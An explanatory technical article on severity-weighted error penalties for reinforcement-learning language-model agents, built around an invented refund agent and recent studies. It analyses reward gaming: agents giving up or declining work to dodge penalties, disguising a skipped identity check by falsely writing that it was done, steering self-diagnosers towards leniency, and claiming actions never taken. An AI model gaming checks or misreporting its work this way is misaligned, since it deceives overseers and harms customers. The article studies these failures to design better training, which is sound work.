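# Severity-weighted error penalties in training language-model agents: do they improve reliability or invite gaming?

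## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning and what an error penalty adds

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool such as a database search or a payment system, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and a training algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score depends only on whether the agent finished the task. Some developers also subtract an error penalty for each mistake along the way, with larger penalties for worse mistakes.

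Penalty sizes vary widely. *BLPO* (2026), a training method tested on simulated household chores and online shopping, gives a reward of 10 for success and subtracts 0.1 for each malformed output, so a hundred malformed outputs would cancel one success. *From History to State* (2026) uses graded penalties for a shopping agent: 0.08 for clicking on a product it has already visited, 0.10 for choosing a wrong option, and 0.25 for buying before filling in the required options.

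### A refund agent

For example, an agent might handle refund requests for a shop by looking up the order, confirming the customer's identity, and paying the refund. It earns a reward of 1 for doing this correctly. It can also make three kinds of error, each with a severity weight that sets its penalty relative to the others: 0.1 for a malformed tool call, which the payment system rejects; 0.3 for skipping the identity check; and 1.0 for sending the refund to the wrong customer.

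The refund agent is invented, but its errors are ordinary. The customer-service rules in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) flag an agent that skips required security questions, opens an account based on a name alone, or refunds more than the customer paid. A similar agent is already in use at the company T-Tech. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained this customer-support agent with ten checks for violations, each weighted between 0.1 and 0.5. Its tools only read records, so it cannot pay anyone by mistake. Its penalty also multiplies the reward, whereas the refund agent's penalty is subtracted from the reward.

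### From one attempt to a training update

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to success, failure or the step limit. The agent receives the outcome reward at the end of the episode, and this reward depends only on whether, or how well, the agent did the task. Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers, compares the final state of the database with the state it should be in, as *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes. If that were the only check, a refund agent that never verified the customer's identity but happened to pay the right person would receive the full reward.

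Training then adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$. Most current work on language models uses policy-gradient methods, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. These methods move the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $s_t$ is the transcript up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's next action, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave that action. The gradient of the log-probability points towards parameters that would make the action more likely. The advantage, $A_t$, is how much better or worse the attempt or step scored than the baseline it is compared with. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage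 of zero changes nothing.

An attempt's reward is usually compared with the rewards of other attempts at the same task. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common such method for agents, the model attempts a task several times, often eight, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, $A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, though some variants don't. Every step of an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Suppose a refund attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so before any division each step of a successful attempt gets +0.75 and each step of a failed one gets −0.25. If the agent skips an identity check during a successful attempt, that step also gets +0.75, so training on outcomes alone can teach the agent to skip the check.

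Successful attempts often contain errors. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to diagnose errors in 2,880 attempts at household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Successful attempts had an average of 3.4 verified errors, compared with 5.1 in failed attempts.

The model learns nothing from a same-outcome group, one in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, however much the attempts differed along the way. If all eight attempts earn 1, the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight earn 0. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reviews several variants of GRPO and points out that any baseline computed from the group itself gives zero advantage when the rewards are equal.

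Same-outcome groups are common both early and late in training. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that, with eight attempts per group, 66% of groups are wasted when the agent succeeds 5% of the time, and 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time likewise wastes 66% of its groups, because all eight attempts succeed. In the ALFWorld runs of Zhu and colleagues, same-outcome groups made up 59–64% of the total, and about 75% by the end of training with two of the methods they compared. For a refund agent, the late stage is the harder problem, because the agent is nearly good enough to deploy but still skips identity checks, and most of its training data no longer has any effect.

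### The penalised reward

An error penalty changes the number that goes into the comparison. In its plainest form the reward for an episode becomes

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda \sum_k w_k\, n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of errors of kind $k$ in the episode and $w_k$ is the severity weight of that kind. The penalty strength $\lambda$ multiplies all the weights at once, and developers may change it during training. The product $\lambda w_k$ is the penalty coefficient, the price of one error of that kind. Something also has to do the counting. This is the detector, which may be a fixed rule, a judging model or the agent's own diagnosis of its attempt. Not every method follows the formula to the letter (Zhu and colleagues, for instance, charge for errors per step instead of the raw count), but it is the natural starting point.

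With $\lambda = 0.5$, a malformed call reduces the refund agent's reward by 0.05, a skipped identity check by 0.15, and a refund to the wrong customer by 0.50. The table applies these penalties to two groups of four attempts. Under the outcome reward alone, all eight advantages would be zero.

| Group | What happened in the attempt | Penalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | No errors | 1.00 | +0.11 |
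| All succeeded | Two malformed calls | 0.90 | +0.01 |
| All succeeded | Skipped identity check | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| All succeeded | Skipped identity check, one malformed call | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| All failed | Gave up without opening an account | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| All failed | One malformed call, then gave up | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| All failed | Checked identity, then paid the wrong customer | −0.50 | −0.20 |
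| All failed | Skipped identity check, paid the wrong customer | −0.65 | −0.35 |

Developers hope that penalties will let the agent learn from groups like the successful one, which would otherwise have given no training signal. Training now reinforces the clean attempt and discourages the two that skipped the identity check. Zhu and colleagues found that on ALFWorld, 95% of groups had a usable difference in credit with their penalties, compared with 41% under plain GRPO. Developers also hope the agent will make fewer of the most serious mistakes, since paying the wrong customer is penalised ten times as heavily as a malformed call. But credit is still relative to the group, so the attempt with two malformed calls ends up slightly above zero because other attempts in the group did worse.

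In the failed group, the largest positive advantage goes to the attempt in which the agent gave up at once, so the penalty can encourage avoidance. Avoidance means getting fewer penalties by attempting the penalised kind of action less often, whether or not that is desirable. An agent cannot skip the identity check if it never opens an account, or pay the wrong person if it never pays a refund. Avoidance can be a form of gaming, which is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Many sensible detectors make avoidance possible. For example, the rule on unauthorised cancellations and deletions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* counts a violation only when the agent carries out the action. This is the right definition of the error, but it also means that an agent that does less has fewer chances to commit one.

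An agent can lower its rate of unsupported statements by answering less, so Stoianov and colleagues also tracked how often it answered. When they added a penalty for breaking response rules, the share of answers flagged for unsupported or rule-breaking statements fell from 26.7% to 17.2%, while the share of requests that got a text answer rose from 70.0% to 79.8%. A penalty may therefore make an agent answer less, but it doesn't always. The penalty Stoianov and colleagues used multiplies the score, so it takes nothing from an attempt that has already scored zero and would leave the four failed attempts in the table tied.

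A little algebra shows where caution starts to pay. Suppose the refund agent has found an account that belongs to the right customer with probability $p$. Paying earns 1 if the account is right and costs $\lambda$ if it is wrong, so the expected reward is $p - \lambda(1-p)$. Declining earns 0. Paying is the better choice only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Without a penalty the threshold is zero, so the agent does best to pay whenever there is any chance that paying is right. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it should pay when it is more than one-third sure, and at $\lambda = 4$ when it is more than 80% sure. A shop would presumably want a threshold near 80%. But an agent can respond to the higher threshold by checking more carefully, which raises $p$, or by declining more requests, which leaves $p$ unchanged. Both reduce the penalty. Training reinforces whichever of the two appears in the sampled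 attempts, and declining is easier to discover by chance.

### When extra rewards change the best policy

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the task's own reward to guide learning, and its hazards predate language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

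Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle example to a short row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. If later rewards are not discounted, the total eventually exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

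The remedy comes from the paper that the slides explain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a reward to each move without changing which policies are best, provided the addition is a difference in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the move, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position, a move forward still gains 3 but a move back now loses 3. The total reward for the round trip is −2, as it was before the shaping. The additions over an episode telescope, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $T$ is the number of moves. If the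 potential of every final state is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. The value of every action available in a state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of those actions stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people sometimes overstate. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the task. This means that no other form is safe for all possible tasks, but as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, not every other addition is harmful.

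Error penalties generally don't take a form that guarantees the best policy stays the same. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own automatically written reward functions, some of which may include penalties for stagnation, lack this guarantee.

An error penalty differs from potential-based shaping only at the end of the episode. Let the potential be minus the total penalty so far, $\Phi(s) = -\lambda\sum_k w_k n_k(s)$, where $n_k(s)$ counts the errors of kind $k$ in the transcript up to that point. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, an error of kind $k$ changes the potential by $-\lambda w_k$, which is exactly the penalty. But shaping requires the potential to return to zero at the end, so its last step would add back everything subtracted for errors, which an error penalty does not do.

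Putting the repayment back would restore the guarantee but remove much of the benefit. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so they would all receive the same shaping total, and subtracting the group mean would cancel it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task in which an episode that ends in lava and one that reaches the goal have the same discounted shaping total, so only the task reward separates them. At the level of whole episodes, a developer cannot have both the guarantee and a signal from groups whose attempts all have the same outcome. Hu and colleagues faced the same choice with a bonus for partial progress, and deliberately kept the final potential in the reward, accepting a changed objective so that failed attempts could be told apart. Bahrpeyma reviews a more permissive method that corrects the added reward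 using the agent's running estimates of each action's value, but GRPO has no learned value model to supply those estimates.

How much the lost guarantee matters depends on the error. A malformed call does little harm in itself, and a developer who penalises it mostly wants the agent to learn the task faster, so any change in the optimal policy is a side effect. Refunding the wrong customer is harmful, but the outcome reward is 0 whether the agent does that or gives up. A guarantee to preserve the best policy under that reward would leave the two ranked equally, so here the developer wants the penalty to change the optimal policy. How far the policy shifts, and whether towards careful checking or towards refusing customers, depends on what the detector counts as an error and how large the penalty is for each.

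## Choosing which errors to penalise and how to detect them

A penalty can only discourage errors that the developer can detect, and checking only the final result misses many of them. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined transcripts of three models working on Tau-Bench's retail and airline tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the attempts that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking the company's policy, misreporting data or claiming to have done something the agent never did. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to find the violations, so the figures include any mistakes GPT-5 made.

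Rules, judging models and the agent's own diagnosis can all find such errors, but each misses different ones.

### Rules

The simplest rules use what the environment already reports. If the payment system's parser rejects a tool call, the call was malformed. Xiaomi's training report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such rules for malformed markup, invalid tool names and malformed arguments. Rules can also detect well-formed actions that achieve nothing. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" when, for instance, an agent tries to heat a tomato before reaching the microwave, and Zhu and colleagues used that message to count wasted steps.

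A failed call isn't always the agent's fault, though. If the payment system is down, a valid refund request fails too. Xiaomi uses rules to identify infrastructure failures so that they don't count against the model. It also separates detecting an error from acting on it. A rule can drop the flagged text from training, change its advantage, or just record that it appeared, so a developer can see what a new rule catches before attaching a penalty to it.

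Rules about procedure are harder to write. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested detectors on a simulated refund desk, where the agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the order is eligible before paying. Mohammadi used a script to produce correct runs, then introduced one fault into each copy, making 50 faulty runs for each of six kinds of fault. One detector was a set of eight rules that covered, for example, the order of steps and the amount paid. Another was a 14-billion-parameter judging model told to check every step.

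| Injected fault | Caught by the rules | Caught by the 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Policy looked up for an invented product | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Stopping before acting or replying | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
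| Invented promise added to the reply | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Correct runs wrongly flagged | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The rules missed two kinds of fault completely because none of the eight required the agent to read the policy and none checked the reply. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the full sequence of tools. It caught all 50 runs with the wrong lookup and flagged no correct ones, but the correct runs all came from a script that works in the same order every time. When a real model ran the refund desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the original checks had passed. Some of those 27 may have skipped something important, but others may have taken a reasonable route that the script didn't, and a penalty would train the agent to avoid that route.

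### Judging models

A judging model can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, like the wrong lookup in the table. But the 14B judge missed most of the invented promises, although it had the whole transcript. In one run the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records, and the judge went through all six steps and passed the run. Taking the majority of three verdicts tripled the judging compute and didn't help, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

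The share of faults that a judge flags can also be misleading. Mohammadi gave the same model only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that don't change the reply, but it flagged the correct versions just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct versions and calls the result paired discrimination, which was zero for these four kinds. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so its 99% detection rate is worthless.

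Results on injected faults may also overstate how well a judge detects errors. When a model ran Mohammadi's refund desk, 13 of its 60 episodes broke a rule or ended wrongly. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, though it caught 44 of the 50 injected early stops in a rerun of the main test. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and replied as if it had resolved the request.

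Judges also have trouble finding the faulty step, which matters if penalties apply to individual steps. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 household episodes of 30 steps with one injected error each. The models picked the right step 56–59% of the time. Small models fine-tuned on the same kind of data scored almost 100%, but they had learned to rely on where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which in those episodes was at the injected error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points.

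Even people agree less about which error was critical when episodes are long. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) marked the critical error in failed attempts. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service attempts averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding attempts averaging 120.

### The agent's own diagnosis

In FAULT, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, the agent's own model reads the transcript after each episode and lists the errors. FAULT estimates a penalty for each kind of error from how it relates to success, and applies that penalty to the steps where the errors occurred. Using the same model avoids running a separate judge throughout training, but the model first has to learn to diagnose errors.

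For ALFWorld, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a teacher. It read the 2,880 attempts and their outcomes, and described each error with a label of its own choosing, a brief explanation, a step number and an exact quote from that step. Because the same mistake could be labelled in many ways, which made errors hard to count, GPT-5.6 Sol also sorted the labels into a table of 8 broad families and 25 specific mechanisms. One mechanism, "search-state amnesia", covers agents that treat places they have already searched as unexplored. The researchers then froze the table, chose 20 categories that were common enough to penalise, and fine-tuned the agent to reproduce the teacher's diagnoses.

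During reinforcement learning, the agent writes three diagnoses of each episode, each listing up to five errors. A listed error counts only if it names a category in the table, cites a step that took place, and includes a quote that appears word for word in that step. FAULT averages the three counts, so an error that only one diagnosis reports counts as a third of an error. The agent can also report errors that fit nowhere in the table, but FAULT doesn't penalise them.

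Of the 14,484 errors the teacher reported, 13,820 (95.4%) passed the same check of steps and quotes, and the rest all failed on the quote. The check catches fabricated evidence, but it can't establish that the reported error is real, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a diagnosis quotes the payment call as evidence that the refund agent skipped the identity check. The quote would be genuine even if the agent had checked the customer's identity five steps earlier.

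A penalty can also fall on a useful step. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent had to deliver a hot tomato and wrongly assumed it had already done the heating. It examined the tomato, found it cold, and then heated it. FAULT assigned about 10% of the episode's penalty to the examination that exposed the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues compared the newly trained diagnoser with the teacher on 200 attempts that it hadn't trained on. Of the errors it reported, 81% matched the teacher's by broad family (precision), but it missed 44% of the errors that the teacher found (a recall of 0.56). It placed the main error within two steps of the teacher's location 48% of the time, below the 60% minimum that Zhu and colleagues had set. Its off-table rate, which tracks reports that don't fit the table, was 31%, above the limit of 10%. All of these figures measure agreement with another model, so they count the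 diagnoser as correct when it copies the teacher's mistakes.

The diagnoser improved somewhat during training. In a separate test on training episodes, recall rose from 0.66 to 0.71 over 160 updates, and the off-table rate fell from 32% to 16%. A combined precision and recall score on specific mechanisms held steady, while a version that gives rare mechanisms equal weight fell by 0.015. These results come from a single training run.

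### Why the agent gets no reward for its diagnoses

When an agent's diagnosis of its own errors sets its penalty, reporting fewer errors earns a higher reward. If training reinforced diagnoses according to that reward, the agent would learn to report no errors. FAULT prevents this by leaving the diagnosis tokens out of the policy gradient, so the reward adjusts only the probability of what the model wrote while doing the task.

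However, the same weights produce both the actions and the diagnoses, so every update to the agent also changes the diagnoser. This could accidentally make the diagnoses more lenient, but the update never directly rewards leniency.

Leniency is more likely to arise from what the agent writes in its transcript. The diagnoser reads the agent's reasoning, so if writing "identity already confirmed" tends to get a skipped check past it, training will reinforce writing that. Any judge that reads the agent's text has this weakness. Sharing weights with the agent may make it worse, because a model that misreads a policy while acting may well misread it again while diagnosing. In Mohammadi's test, the judge that passed seven of the thirteen bad episodes was the same model that had produced them, but this is only suggestive because no different judge was tested for comparison.

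The rise in recall is some evidence that FAULT's diagnoser didn't become more lenient. But Zhu and colleagues compared its output with the teacher's original diagnoses throughout, so the test is less informative about errors that took new forms during training. They also tried a frozen diagnoser, which can't drift through shared weights, though the agent can still influence it through the transcript. The agent then succeeded on 82.8% of tasks, against 91.0% with the full method. But that run also kept the penalty strength constant, and a run with constant strength and a shared diagnoser reached only 79.1%. These are single runs that differ in other ways too, so they don't clearly show whether sharing weights helped or hurt.

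### When one form of an error is easier to detect than another

Imperfect detection changes the price that the agent effectively pays. Let $c = \lambda w$ be the penalty coefficient, $d$ the probability that the detector catches an error, and $f$ the probability that it flags the agent for doing the same thing correctly. The expected penalty is $dc$ for making the error and $fc$ for getting it right, so getting it right saves

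$$(d-f)\,c$$

The difference $d-f$ is Mohammadi's paired discrimination. For the judge that saw only the request and reply, it was zero on faults that leave the reply unchanged. A penalty based on that judge's verdicts would therefore not have taught an agent to avoid those faults, however large the coefficient.

Now suppose the refund agent can skip the identity check openly, by going straight to the payment, or disguise the omission by first writing that it has confirmed the customer's identity. The detector catches the open version 90% of the time and the disguised version 10% of the time. With a coefficient of 1, the expected penalties are 0.9 and 0.1, so switching to the disguised version lowers the expected penalty by 0.8, even though the agent still skips the check.

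Actually checking the customer's identity reduces the penalty by 0.9 if there are no false alarms, only 0.1 more than switching does. If the check lowers the expected outcome reward by more than 0.1, perhaps because some customers lose patience and leave, the disguised version scores best. Doubling the coefficient raises the reduction from switching to 1.6, but the check's advantage over switching rises only to 0.2. An agent can end up exploiting the detector without planning to.

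Real differences in detection can be even larger. The 14B judge in Mohammadi's test detected an invented apology voucher all 8 times it appeared, but detected only one of the 42 cases of the other three invented promises. With a coefficient of 1, the average penalty would be 1.00 for promising the voucher and about 0.02 for making one of the other promises.

A developer can narrow such gaps by matching the detector to the error. A rule that requires an identity lookup in the tool log before each payment catches both versions of the skipped check, because neither produces one. An invented promise appears only in the reply, so detecting it probably requires a judge, which the developer should test on many different wordings.

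### Errors that are a normal part of the work

Some events look like errors but are part of competent work. A programmer fixing a bug often runs a test that fails, changes the code and runs the test again. For coding tasks that come with a known fix, Xiaomi requires certain tests to fail before the fix is applied. If training penalised every failing test, the agent could avoid the penalty by testing less often or by writing tests that can't fail. It would then record fewer errors, but there would be less evidence that its code worked.

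One solution is a separate category for reasonable steps that don't get anywhere. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. Neutral steps include exploration and outside failures, such as a valid web address that returns an error. Repeating a failed action without changing approach counts as incorrect. By this standard, an agent's first run of a failing test is neutral, but running it again on unchanged code is incorrect.

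FAULT can make a similar distinction. In an example Zhu and colleagues chose as an illustration, an agent searched for a lettuce and failed to find it. FAULT did not penalise first visits to places that had no lettuce, and put the whole penalty on two returns to places the agent had already searched. But Fan and colleagues found that judging models often confuse neutral steps with errors. Where a judge can't reliably tell them apart, it is safer to penalise only the repeated failure, which a rule can detect by comparing each call with earlier ones.

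Developers must also decide how to count errors that follow from other errors. Fan and colleagues mark every later step that depends on a mistake as incorrect until the agent corrects it, whereas under FAULT's instructions a chain of consequences counts as one error. If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's account and takes four more steps there, it makes five errors by Fan and colleagues' method but only one by FAULT's. Counting every step encourages the agent to correct itself early, but it also favours agents that give up. The smallest of the five models that Fan and colleagues studied had the lowest success rate, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

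## Setting the severity weights

Once a detector finds an error, the severity weight determines how large a penalty that error carries compared with others. Developers can choose the weights by hand or estimate them from the agent's past attempts.

### Weights chosen by hand

You, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SyncPlan*, trained a language model to plan for several game characters at once, such as two cooks sharing a kitchen. The model writes a list of actions for each character, and a program carries out the lists. A plan can fail in four ways, each with its own weight:

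- 0.1 for a syntax error, where the program can't read some or all of the plan. The weight is multiplied by the share of instructions that are malformed.
- 0.3 for a semantic error, where the plan is readable but refers to something that doesn't exist.
- 1.0 for a deadlock, where characters wait for each other forever.
- 0 for running out of time, although the plan still misses the bonuses for succeeding and for finishing early.

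The refund agent's weights are also 0.1 for a malformed call, 0.3 for a skipped identity check and 1.0 for a payment to the wrong customer.

You et al. are inconsistent about which errors they penalize more. In their main text, they say they penalize syntax errors more than semantic errors because an unreadable plan is usually useless, while a plan with a semantic error may still make some progress. But the values in their appendix, which they used in training, penalize syntax errors less. They did not train with other values, so their results don't show which order works better.

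Hand-set weights can also combine with the rest of the reward to rank a worse attempt above a better one. A plan in SyncPlan earns up to 0.15 for the share of its actions that the characters complete, and up to 0.25 for keeping to a target length. Suppose two plans have the same length, but one is completely unreadable and the other has a semantic error. The unreadable plan completes nothing and loses 0.1. The other loses 0.3 and can earn back at most 0.15 by completing actions, so it scores at least 0.05 lower even if the characters had almost finished. In a group with only these two plans, training would reinforce the unreadable one. This may matter little in SyncPlan, because supervised training first teaches the model to write readable plans. A developer can catch such reversals with little effort by scoring a few invented attempts before training starts.

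Written definitions help several people set weights consistently. In *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, the people who write the criteria weight each one from −3 to +3. A −1 marks a small flaw such as an unhelpful tangent, a −2 marks a significant error such as faulty logic, and a −3 marks an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. The benchmark uses these weights for evaluation, not training, but a developer could write similar definitions for an agent's errors.

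On that scale, the worst error counts three times as much as the mildest, and ten times as much for the refund agent. Both ratios are far smaller than the actual difference in harm. A refund to the wrong customer might cost the shop £80, while a malformed call costs a fraction of a penny. If the weights were proportional to those costs, malformed calls would have almost no effect on training, so a developer who wants the agent to learn from both errors has to use a narrower range of weights.

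### What grading adds to a flat penalty

If an agent could avoid every error without any trade-off, any positive weights would lead to the same best policy, which is to make no errors. Grading the weights by severity matters when avoiding one error risks making another. Suppose the tool for checking identity is awkward, and the refund agent makes an average of 1.5 malformed calls for each check it completes. With a flat weight of 0.3 for every error, the average penalty for checking is 0.45, which is more than the 0.3 penalty for skipping the check. Lowering the weight for malformed calls to 0.1 reduces the average penalty for checking to 0.15, which is less than the penalty for skipping. The penalty strength multiplies both penalties, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

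A graded penalty can also separate attempts with the same number of errors. If eight refund attempts all succeed with one error each, a flat penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, so every advantage stays at zero. A graded penalty favours the attempts with milder errors.

The most direct test of different severity scales comes from machine translation, where earlier work often marked words only as right or wrong. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used a model called xCOMET to mark the errors in each translation and label them minor, major or critical. A severity map then turned each label into a reward for every word in the marked passage. They compared five maps for English-to-French translation, starting from a model that had already received supervised training. COMET22 is a learned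 measure of translation quality, and higher scores are better.

| Severity map | Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed standard | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Reversed custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

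The standard map follows Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a framework for grading translation errors. With three levels of severity, it scored only 0.10 higher than the binary map and slightly below the supervised baseline. The custom map scored 1.30 higher than the binary map. Ramos and colleagues conclude that gradual steps between rewards help, and that abrupt ones can destabilise learning.

However, the maps differ in more than the smoothness of their steps. Despite their name, the reversed maps still score correct words highest and critical errors lowest, but they change the sign of the rewards and the spacing between them. The best map has no negative values, and even a word in a critical error earns 1, so it isn't literally a penalty.

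Relative to a correct word, the custom map penalizes minor, major and critical errors by 4, 6 and 7, so the penalty for a critical error is less than twice that for a minor one. The reversed custom map penalizes them by 1, 3 and 7, which separates the severities more sharply over the same range, and COMET22 was 1.27 lower. The reversed standard map penalizes them by 20, 24 and 25, which is close to a large flat penalty, and it did worst by far.

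The sign can also matter, because a model can raise its total reward by writing longer translations if every word scores above zero, or shorter ones if every word scores below zero. Sign, spacing and size all changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them produced the gain. It does show that a graded scale doesn't always work better than a flat one, and that the scale people use to judge errors isn't necessarily a good one for training.

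The gain also depends on the measure. On chrF, which compares a translation with a human one character by character, the score fell from 67.59 after supervised training to 60.07 with the custom map. It fell by similar amounts with the other four maps.

Human judgements were also mixed. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100. Training with the custom severity map averaged 66.9 from one translator and 56.1 from the other, compared with 66.8 and 57.6 for training on a single xCOMET score per sentence. Supervised training alone scored lower, at 64.5 and 54.2. In a second evaluation, which used a different model and included longer passages, word-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher. Neither evaluation compared one severity map with another, so they are evidence about word-level feedback, not about grading errors by severity.

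Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, tested graded penalties on models that check scientific claims against tables, charts and figures. The models can call tools to read a table row or enlarge part of an image. The first malformed tool call adds 0.20 to the penalty, and each later one adds 0.10. The first call that fails to run adds 0.30, and each later one adds 0.15. An attempt that contains a tool error and ends without a valid answer adds another 0.40. The total is capped at 1.5 and is multiplied by 0.1 before it is subtracted from the reward. A single failed call therefore lowers the reward by 0.03, while a correct answer can raise it by as much as 1.

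Zhou and colleagues compared this graded scheme with a sparser one that gave coarser feedback about tool failures, keeping the model, data and other training settings the same. Training curves were smoother with the graded scheme, including the curves for reward, loss and gradient size. Some of this smoothness is expected, because several small penalties change the reward less abruptly than one large one. Zhou and colleagues did not report task accuracy for this comparison, although they did for another part of the reward, so there is no evidence that the smoother training produced a more accurate model.

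*RUBAS* (2026) compares two ways of setting weights when training agents for safety. A judging model scores several aspects of the agent's behaviour, and the weights on those aspects are either set by the judge for each task or fixed by hand for all tasks. Across three models, training with fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point. These weights apply to aspects of behaviour, not individual errors, but the result suggests that tailoring weights to every task may not be worth the effort.

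### Severity weights in rubrics

Much of the recent work on weighting errors uses rubrics, which are checklists that a judging model applies to an answer. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts. *ARES* (2026), which generates rubrics automatically, gives desirable features positive whole-number weights and important failures negative ones, and requires every rubric to contain both.

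The balance between criteria for what to include and criteria for what to avoid affects what a model learns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed rubrics that put 90.2% of their weight on things to include and only 8.6% on things to avoid. After training, models met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A refund agent trained on such a rubric might gain more by adding reassuring sentences to its reply than it would lose by inventing a promise in one of them.

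*Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a prompt for correcting this imbalance. Under this prompt, a model must raise the weight on each thing to avoid until the penalty for a violation is at least as large as what the answer could gain by adding more content. The model may not lower any of these weights.

The same rule gives a useful minimum for an agent's error penalties. The expected penalty for an error, after allowing for errors the detector misses, must exceed the expected reward the agent gains by making it. If skipping the identity check raises the refund agent's chance of success by 0.1, the earlier coefficient of 0.15 is enough with perfect detection, but it is too low if the detector misses half of the skipped checks, because the expected penalty is then only 0.075.

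Some methods let the weights change during training but limit how far. *MetaRubric* (2026) sorts criteria into four classes: nice to have, should have, must have, and contraindications, which are things the answer must not do. At the end of each training stage, a separate round of grading finds which requirements the model still fails, and the method shifts weight towards them. It preserves the original priorities by keeping the classes in the same order and letting no weight rise or fall by a factor of more than the smallest ratio between neighbouring classes. For the refund agent's weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, that ratio is 3. If the agent kept making malformed calls, their weight could rise towards 0.3 but never overtake the weight on skipping the identity check.

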